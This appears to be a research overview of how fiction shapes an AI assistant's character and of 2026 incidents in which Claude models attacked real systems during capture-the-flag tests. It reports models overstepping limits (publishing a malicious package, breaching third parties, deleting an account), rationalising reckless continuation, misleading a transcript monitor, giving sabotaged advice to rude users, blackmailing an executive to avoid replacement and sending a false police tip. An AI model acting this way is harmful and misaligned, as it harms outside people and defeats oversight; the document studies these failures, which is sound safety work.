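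If a model learns from a label only when the label helps it predict other text, labels may work better in original training than in later finetuning. The original training data contains many documents about the same events. News reports and encyclopedias mostly agree about who won an Olympic race, and they seldom confirm what happens in novels, so a label for fiction would help the model predict what other documents contain. A small set of synthetic documents about one false claim provides no such evidence, so experiments that use one may exaggerate how readily a model would believe labelled fiction in its original training.

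## How stories change the character of an AI assistant

A language model might pick up the traits of a character in a story whether or not it treats the story's events as fact. Similarly, someone who watches a lot of crime dramas may start to talk like a detective without thinking the cases were real.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this on the *Assistant*, the helpful character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on thousands of short stories about people, with no AI characters. They then checked how the models behaved in ordinary conversations unrelated to stories.

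### Helpers who give bad advice after an insult

The researchers had a language model write a dialogue between two people and then add narration around it. Each training example paired a user's request for a story with the whole story as the model's reply. The request didn't mention the trait the researchers were trying to pass on.

In each story in the first experiment, one person asks another for advice on a task such as planning a trip. In most stories both stay polite and the advice is good. In the "sabotage" stories, the person asking for help suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 and 2,000 sabotage stories.

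Another model then played a user asking about topics that were not in the stories, such as insulin doses and mortgage payments. After training on the set with 100 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and in none with polite users. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% for the original model and 0.9% for a model trained only on the harmless stories. In one conversation, a trained model gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user was rude.

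The 16% may include cases where the Assistant dropped a safety warning just to placate an angry user who seemed to be rejecting its advice. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fixed messages, in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. For example, a user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen, later insults the Assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen, which is related to naproxen. The GPT-4.1 trained on 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the unsafe option in this test, but the one trained on 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of its replies to rude users, depending on the scenario.

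Kimi K2.6 was easier to change. After training on 100 sabotage stories, it recommended the unsafe option to rude users in 3.2% to 21.5% of replies. But a version trained only on harmless stories also did this in 12.6% of replies in the painkiller scenario, so not all of Kimi's bad advice came from the sabotage stories. The evidence that the trait transfers is strong for 2,000 stories and weaker for 100.

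### A preference shown only by body language

The models in the first experiment could have copied what the helpers said, but the second experiment made this much harder. The helper in each story either worked on spreadsheets with someone or gave them emotional support, and gave good advice in both cases. Only the narration hinted at which kind of task the helper liked. One helper's fingertips settle on the keyboard like a pianist's, while another's fingers stop in mid-air when a spreadsheet function is mentioned. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any in which the narration stated the preference outright.

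After training on 4,000 of these stories, Kimi K2.6 had to choose which of two tasks it would prefer. The table gives the average probability that it chose the first.

| Training | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Stories with no hint of a preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

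The model apparently inferred the helpers' preference and then expressed it too, although no helper had stated one. The preference also spread to logic puzzles, which were not in the stories. An experiment with Latin and botany gave similar results. GPT-4.1 also picked up the helpers' preferences, but neutral stories alone moved it away from spreadsheets, so training on stories can have side effects unrelated to the characters' preferences.

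These results can be explained without assuming that the model believed the helpers existed. Unlike the documents researchers use to plant a false fact, these stories varied in names and situations and shared only how a certain kind of person behaves. The Assistant also still described itself as an AI after picking up the trait. So a reliable fiction label might keep a model from believing a story but not from becoming more like the characters.

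### Which characters the Assistant takes after

To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on two kinds of story at once. In one kind, a helpful character starts talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something. In the other, a dismissive character starts talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. They chose these odd habits because a model was unlikely to pick them up elsewhere.

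The Assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the other character was instead a polite person asking for help, the gap was smaller, at about 30% for the helpful character's habit and 20% for the polite person's. The Assistant is more likely to adopt the habits of characters who resemble it, which *Story Imprinting* calls the *affinity effect*.

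But the model had learned both habits. When a system prompt told it to be dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's animal. In another experiment, the rival character was sarcastic, wrote numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, the model tended to show more of that character's habit and less of the ordinary helper's.

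The Assistant takes more from characters who resemble it, so the effect can also show how the model represents the Assistant. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the university's name on items like a mug or a sweatshirt, and filled it in afterwards. GPT-4.1 picked up the habit of characters from universities like Yale and Cambridge in 49.6% of conversations, and the habit of characters from less prestigious universities in 21.7%.

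In another set of stories, characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. When the characters from elite universities favoured future generations, 54.8% of the model's answers to open questions did too. The figure was 21.1% when those characters favoured people alive today, and 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

The model may represent the Assistant as similar to graduates of elite universities, perhaps because the Assistant is an expert on many technical subjects. The model could instead be deferring to prestige, but that can't easily explain the first result, in which the habit was making irrelevant references to otters or octopuses. Credible sources also made no difference when Slocum and colleagues planted facts, though none of their documents contradicted each other.

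Machines wrote the stories for these experiments, and the stories were short and had little plot. The researchers used them to finetune finished models, except in one experiment with a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. The affinity effect appeared in the base model too, but transfer was substantially weaker when they mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining (a model's original training). A novel among billions of other documents may therefore have much less influence than these stories did.

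There is some evidence that human stories also matter in pretraining. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

### Playing a character or changing many of them

Researchers explain such results in two main ways. The first compares the model to an author who can write many characters, including the Assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this view and credits earlier versions, including one by Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. To predict what people in its training data will say next, a base model has to learn what different kinds of people are like. *Post-training*, the later stage that turns it into a chatbot, then selects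 one such character and refines it.

Novels probably contribute to this cast of characters. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. Adding the novels significantly affected how the model generated characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as made from fragments of many speakers rather than chosen as one complete character, and warns that it may inherit unintended values from them.

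Fiction about AI may supply some of the fragments. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal. In the model's continuation, that goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think Claude's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that particular goal.

The second explanation is that training on stories changes dispositions that many characters share. *Story Imprinting* describes this in terms of the model's internal state. Training links the model's state just after the insult in a story to giving bad advice. The more closely its state after an insult in a conversation resembles that one, in the respects that affect its behavior, the more likely it is to give bad advice there too. On this view, the model has learned that helpful people in general retaliate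 against those who insult them, and it applies this to the Assistant as a helpful person, without having concluded that the Assistant is a particular character.

The best evidence for the first view comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and its answers began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. Nobody had trained it to give such answers, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. Miles Wang and colleagues then found a feature inside GPT-4o that controlled much of this behaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

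The bees and crows fit the second view better. A story about someone else gives no direct evidence about the Assistant, and it is hard to think of an existing character who talks about bees when told not to do something. The model seems to have attached a new habit to a whole class of people. In early trials, stories about AIs also had no more influence than stories about humans, which is surprising if the stories work by giving evidence about one particular AI character.

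Another result from Marks and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it. It assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which would lead to the puzzle, and 1% to "tails". The base model gave each side about 50% on average over many versions of the test. Post-training had therefore affected how the model continued the user's text as well as the Assistant's.

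Some findings fit both views. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models represent emotions as well as finished chatbots do, and takes this as support for persona selection. But both views say that the Assistant reuses what the model learned about people in pretraining. The affinity effect also fits both. A defender of the first view could reasonably say that the model updated its idea of what helpful people are like, and therefore its idea of the Assistant. But they would then have to give up the idea that training mostly selects among existing characters, because stories can also change those characters.

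### Changing what an example implies

If a model learns from what an example implies about a character, developers can change the implication without changing the behaviour the example shows. In 2025 Nevan Wichers and colleagues, and separately Daniel Tan and colleagues, described *inoculation prompting*, in which a model is trained on bad behaviour with an added prompt that asks for it. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained on insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the user in each example explicitly requests insecure code. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

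Bayes' rule shows how the request could make this difference:

odds of malicious after = odds before × P(response | request, malicious) / P(response | request, helpful)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000. On an ordinary request, a malicious programmer might insert a security flaw half the time, and a helpful one might do so by accident 1% of the time. With these invented numbers, each flawed example multiplies the odds by 50, so two examples raise them to 2.5 to 1. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a security class, both programmers would probably supply it, so the flawed code hardly changes the odds.

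Marks and colleagues think finetuning probably does more than update a model's beliefs about which character it is playing. Still, the idea that it updates those beliefs fits two earlier results. Telling a model during training that cheating was fine prevented wider misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's experiment, and an instruction to pretend kept Slocum and colleagues' models from believing false answers.

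It is therefore puzzling that the sabotage stories had any effect. The user had asked for a story, and writing about a saboteur doesn't make the writer one. As with the school play, the request should have kept the story from changing the Assistant's character.

The trait probably transferred because the request was too general. An inoculation prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so the model can predict that behaviour from the prompt. "Write me a story about John and Alex" doesn't indicate that Alex will turn harmful when insulted, so learning this about people like Alex helps the model predict the rest of the story. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the trait into every request, as in "Write a story in which the helper gives bad advice after an insult". If the explanation is right, the trait should transfer much less. It would also mean that a general notice that a text is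 fiction does little to stop the model from picking up its characters' traits, even if the model understands the notice perfectly.

### Adding good AIs to the training data

Many of the best-known AIs in fiction are bad role models, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add stories about AIs that behave well to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was machine-written documents about AIs behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

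Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, meaning against what the AI's developers or users would want. For example, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The training documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The last column shows results for the first set after post-training, with a prompt telling the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless.

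| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit survived post-training. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs throughout ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same kind of document only near the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 42%, worse than the ordinary model's.

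These results are only limited evidence about *stories*. The documents that worked included some science fiction, but many were like short articles explaining what an AI did in a given situation and why. Tice and colleagues also tried real narratives, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give Huck a loyal AI companion, but these did much worse. One possible reason is that much of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and the AI companion rarely faces decisions such as whether to deceive its developers. The affinity effect suggests another, that such a companion may not behave much like a chatbot giving advice.

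In the tests, the models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The models were also far smaller than current ones. Adding the good documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained models on narrowly bad behaviour.

### Whether the new character lasts

Developers can also add such documents in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The results so far are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that documents about the principles Claude should follow improved its behaviour in new situations, and that the improvement could survive later training by reward. Chloe Li and colleagues found that documents about a model's intended values affected what it learned from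 later examples. But Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when they trained models to reason.

Baines and colleagues then ran their own tests, with models that assigned crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing work fairly. They next trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

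The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. So few examples had such a large effect because the other 98% fitted both motives equally well, and only these 164 showed which motive to follow.

The documents also only partly made up for charter rules that the examples left out. In the same model, GLM-4.5-Air, they raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. These experiments used an invented, fairly simple task, usually with one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the public ones.

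The two versions of the charter model sounded almost the same in conversation. Both could recite the rules, and both said about equally often that they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Unlike the helpers in the spreadsheet stories, which passed on a preference they had never stated, these models kept stating a preference after they had stopped acting on it.

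## When Claude models took the real internet for a simulation

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems while taking security tests. The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice machine to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

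Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. It announced three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, it reported that it had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each involving 10 to 34 hours of work.

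| Model | What it did | What it took the real systems for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one system's credentials to enter a company's database | Parts of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Lost its assigned target, scanned nearby addresses and broke into another organisation's system | A replica of the internet, with targets meant for other contestants |
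| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, couldn't end the task, and entered another organisation's machine | Machines connected with the exercise |

Only Mythos 5 and the internal model called the internet a simulation. The two Opus models mostly thought they were still inside the exercise. That is a different mistake, because an exercise can include real machines.

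### Anthropic's change of explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the July announcement, attributed the behaviour mainly to a false belief. The prompt had told the models they were offline, so they assumed that whatever they found was part of the exercise. People who design these exercises often add realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. The announcement called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

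A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models themselves. The models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing in the simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment called these faults *biased reasoning* and *recklessness*. In it, Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the older explanation, that a model had believed false information about its environment.

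For the September assessment, researchers read the reasoning that the models wrote before each action. They also stopped transcripts partway to ask the model questions. In a method called *resampling*, they edited transcripts to see how the model would continue from that point.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 tried to solve its exercise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and waiting for its fictional target to install it. It spent most of the run getting an account. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, a step Anthropic considers unlikely to be part of any such exercise.

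Early in the run, the model noticed that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then decided it was probably in a simulation. According to the July announcement, two of its reasons were that it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and that the systems showed a date in 2026. When security companies' scanners later installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors.

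The date should not have counted as evidence of a simulation, because a real system and a simulated one would both show 2026. A model's training data ends months before people start to use the model, so the true date is nearly always later than the data would suggest. The same reasoning recurred in later tests, where a model argued that certificates on the real internet would be dated 2025. A model that makes this mistake could also dismiss real news as invented when it conflicts with the model's outdated knowledge.

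To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system, the researchers showed each output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% was real.

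Some of that gap is reasonable. The fresh copies had not seen the prompt saying there was no internet access, and someone who trusts that prompt should need more evidence to conclude that a system is real. The 79% also counts only hits, not false alarms, so a copy that called everything real would have scored 100%.

But enough contrary evidence should outweigh the model's trust in the prompt. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each output is 1.5 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Twelve independent outputs would multiply the odds of the real internet by about 130, making it more likely than a simulation. The outputs weren't fully independent, because one good replica would get many details right. Still, the run lasted almost 1,900 actions, and the model became less likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems.

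The researchers measured this by stopping the transcript at many points and asking the model whether its actions might have real effects. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The answers also changed when the software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary to save space. After the second summary, acknowledgement rose from near zero to about 40%. The network had not changed, so the model's answers apparently depended heavily on how its context described events.

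Mythos 5's answers also depended on how the question was put. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

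Mythos 5's reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead a second model that Anthropic uses to check transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

### What stopped Mythos 5

If Mythos 5 was acting on a false belief, evidence against that belief should have changed its actions. The researchers tested this by resampling the run from action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan. In some versions they added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details.

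At this point, adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Adding signs of a simulation didn't significantly change its actions either. In one version, the model wrote that it was "proceeding regardless" after describing what it saw as either the real index or a very complete simulation.

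The model could say that a system might be real without saying that its own actions might hurt anyone. The researchers resampled from this point and an earlier one, and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It said they might in 10% of answers normally and 17% after signs of reality, a difference that could be due to chance.

An unambiguous statement worked much better. When the output included a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

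Instructions about what the model was allowed to do also worked, but their effect soon weakened. The researchers inserted a message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task, near the points where the model had done harm. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when this message was the last thing it had read. When one, two or three of its own turns followed the message, the rate fell to 55%, 45% and 40% respectively. Without the message, it never stopped. The other two models the researchers studied in depth showed the same pattern.

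The message didn't say whether anything was real. If the network turns out to be open, the statement "You do not have internet access" is false, but an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies. Anthropic now advises its testing partners to state limits as instructions.

### Signs of doubt inside the model

Researchers also looked for signs of unstated doubt about the simulation in Mythos 5's internal activations. They used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that translates activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. Mythos 5 referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19%), the tool's description contained a signal that the environment was real, although the model's nearby text expressed no such doubt. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout, the tool described a real payment page.

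Another tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. Activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in similar comparison sentences.

These results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The first tool can confabulate, and its description of a real payment page may reflect what the page looked like rather than what the model concluded about it. Similarly, a person watching a film can represent a house fire without believing it is happening. The 19% would be more informative if we could compare it with the rate for a model that really was using a simulated website.

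The first tool also described some of the model's answers as rationalisations, using phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Such signals were stable in only 103 (about 4%) of the 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless. Anthropic points out that the phrase may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

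### The model that checked

The internal research model took the question of reality more seriously. It came across the public internet while looking for its practice target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real.

The model had mixed evidence about whether it was on the real internet. Security certificates matched the real ones, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies came implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet with a future date. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

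The model judged 31% of the evidence from its testing period to be signs of the real internet, 38% to be signs of a simulation and 24% to be ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. Fresh copies of the same model judged 66% of that evidence to be signs of the real internet. When the researchers replayed the testing period, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its original conclusion was not a fluke.

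The July announcement had presented the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when the researchers resampled from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. They then varied what the model saw or wrote at that moment.

| Change | Runs in which the model backed down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details edited to look fictional | 0% |
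| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

This model reliably changed course once its reasoning included a statement that the target was real, unlike Mythos 5 when it was given added clues. The difficulty was getting it to reach that conclusion. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because putting a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a much stronger intervention than showing it a clue.

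If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within 13 stretches. But if it tended to make the same decision every time, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model seems to have kept trying to finish the task because it had no acceptable way to give up. In another version, where the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When it received only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

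A user told the model that it had treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence of reality, and asked if that was biased. Every answer admitted at least some bias, and 28% also switched to the view that the internet was real. But the question was leading, so some of these answers may only show that the model tends to agree with criticism.

### Knowing the target is real

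Claude Opus 4.7 mostly recognized that its target was real. After failing to find the flag on its practice target, it searched more widely and found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the company's website even though it had written that the site and its 433 users were real.

When the researchers stopped the transcript and asked, the model described the company as real in 89% of answers and itself as authorised to access the system in 75%. It rated an arrangement between the company and the organisers as the most likely explanation. But it had not checked, and its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of resampled runs. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had.

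Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against the target (about 69% of runs before and 67% after), since the model had already identified the company as real. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read data. An explicit ban from the user reduced the rate to zero.

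Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. "CTF" stands for capture the flag, so the model could easily have taken these accounts as evidence that the site was part of the exercise.

The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar assumption. It never called its environment simulated, but in 87% of its written reasoning it treated the machines it attacked as connected with the exercise. It also tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has not studied this incident as closely as the other three.

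### Honest error, bent reasoning or indifference

Honest error can explain only some of the models' behaviour. Their developers had told them something false, and security exercises are often realistic. The internal model stopped when it finally recognised a real company, and Mythos 5 abandoned its original route after an explicit statement. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. But honest error doesn't explain why Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as the evidence of a real network grew, or why it admitted more when it thought operators wouldn't read the answer. It also doesn't explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which knew the company was real.

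Mythos 5 seems to have cared whether things were real, because it looked for a simulated route after learning that the original one was real. An indifferent model would have had no reason to do that. Five times it noted that its next step would work on either a real or a simulated internet, which could suggest indifference, but none of those steps was harmful in itself. The results better fit the narrower claim that certainty that a system was real could stop Mythos 5, but a serious possibility usually wasn't enough. How much doubt should stop an agent is a separate question that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

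The third reading is that the task distorted the models' reasoning. On this view, they could continue only if the internet was simulated, so they required stronger evidence to accept that it was real. This reading fits the internal model best. That model kept looking for targets it could treat as simulated, and usually gave up when it had an easy way to stop. As in some theories of delusion, a model could notice that something was wrong and still fail to reject an unlikely explanation.

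But bias need not come from a motive. A language model predicts text that fits its context, and by the middle of the run Mythos 5's context contained many passages calling the internet simulated, so another such passage was a likely continuation. This would help explain why fresh copies judged the evidence better, why a summary could suddenly change the model's answers, and why reminders stopped working within a few turns. Anthropic suspects that this effect contributed.

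An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could keep the unfinished task but replace the model's earlier remarks about a simulation with neutral ones. If momentum is the main cause, the bias should mostly disappear. They could also keep the remarks but give the model nothing to gain from a simulation. If the task causes the bias, it should disappear in this second test.

The incidents have different explanations. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, while the internal model seems to have reasoned badly about a question it did try to answer. Mythos 5 reasoned badly and also continued after admitting that the target might be real.

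All of these experiments come from Anthropic, which has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study. It has also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a separate Anthropic document and relies only on that document.

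### Learning to expect a simulation

Training may also have led the models to expect simulations. Developers often use imitation websites and applications when they train agents by reward. If nearly every system a model encounters in training is simulated, it can assume that they all are and rarely be wrong. In signal detection terms, it learns a very strict criterion for "real", which then causes it to mistake real systems for simulated ones on the actual internet.

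Researchers found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used the fact that it was in a simulation to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. In one episode, it had to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then used it anyway because it was in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Some of the tasks in these episodes had a fault that made the intended solution impossible.

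The model correctly believed that those websites were simulated and wrongly treated that as permission to misbehave. But such episodes were rare and became less common as training went on, so they probably don't explain the whole problem, and Anthropic found no single cause.

Training can also reduce the bias. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't succeed. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers this a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. This copy averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

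Agents can also do harm on real websites without being mistaken about what is real. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. A model with that task might fill in a form without considering that anyone would read it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also lists several kinds of less serious misbehaviour, including a case where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

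The UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious case in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. This model can therefore overstep its limits even without being falsely told that it is offline.

### Newer models

Researchers had newer models continue the transcripts from the points where the original models were about to do harm. From the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Mythos 5 itself held back on the next turn in about 23% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in 100%. In the internal model's transcript, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. These tests covered only one turn, and the newer models were continuing another model's work.

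Anthropic therefore also built new exercises, run on a simulated internet, that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, and each model's average score for biased reasoning in a separate set of tests.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Biased reasoning (1 is best) |
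|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | about 4.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | about 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | about 1.6 |

Both newer models did much better than Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7 did serious harm far less often than Mythos 5 even though its reasoning was slightly more biased, so biased reasoning can't fully explain why Mythos 5 behaved so badly. The difference may come from how persistent or capable the models are, or how willing they are to act on a convenient conclusion.

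In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 said the whole environment was fake in 76% of such runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people it dealt with for bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, so the models may have been responding to flaws in it. For example, another model wrote the messages that appeared to come from people, and some may have sounded machine-written. Harmful actions could be less common on the real internet, or about as common if the models decide that it is fake too.

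### Behaving worse when a scenario seems real

An earlier experiment found the opposite relation between stated belief and behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic had models work as an email assistant at a fictional company, where they learned from emails that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive much more often when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was a test. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic mentions substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

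The two results can both be right, because what a model does in a test depends on what it thinks the test is for. Most models would notice that an email about an affair might be a test of whether they resort to blackmail, so a model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well. The task in a capture-the-flag exercise is to attack, so a model that thinks everything is part of the exercise has a reason to continue. Making models more suspicious of being tested might therefore reduce blackmail in one kind of scenario and increase attacks on real systems in another.

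In both cases, researchers sorted the runs by what the models had said, so the results don't show that the models' beliefs caused their behaviour. A model might call a scenario fake because it has already decided to attack. The experiment with the internal research model is stronger evidence because the researchers wrote the statement into the model's reasoning. Inserting "this is real" stopped the attack every time, while inserting "this is simulated" never stopped it.

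## What a confusion of fiction and reality does to a goal

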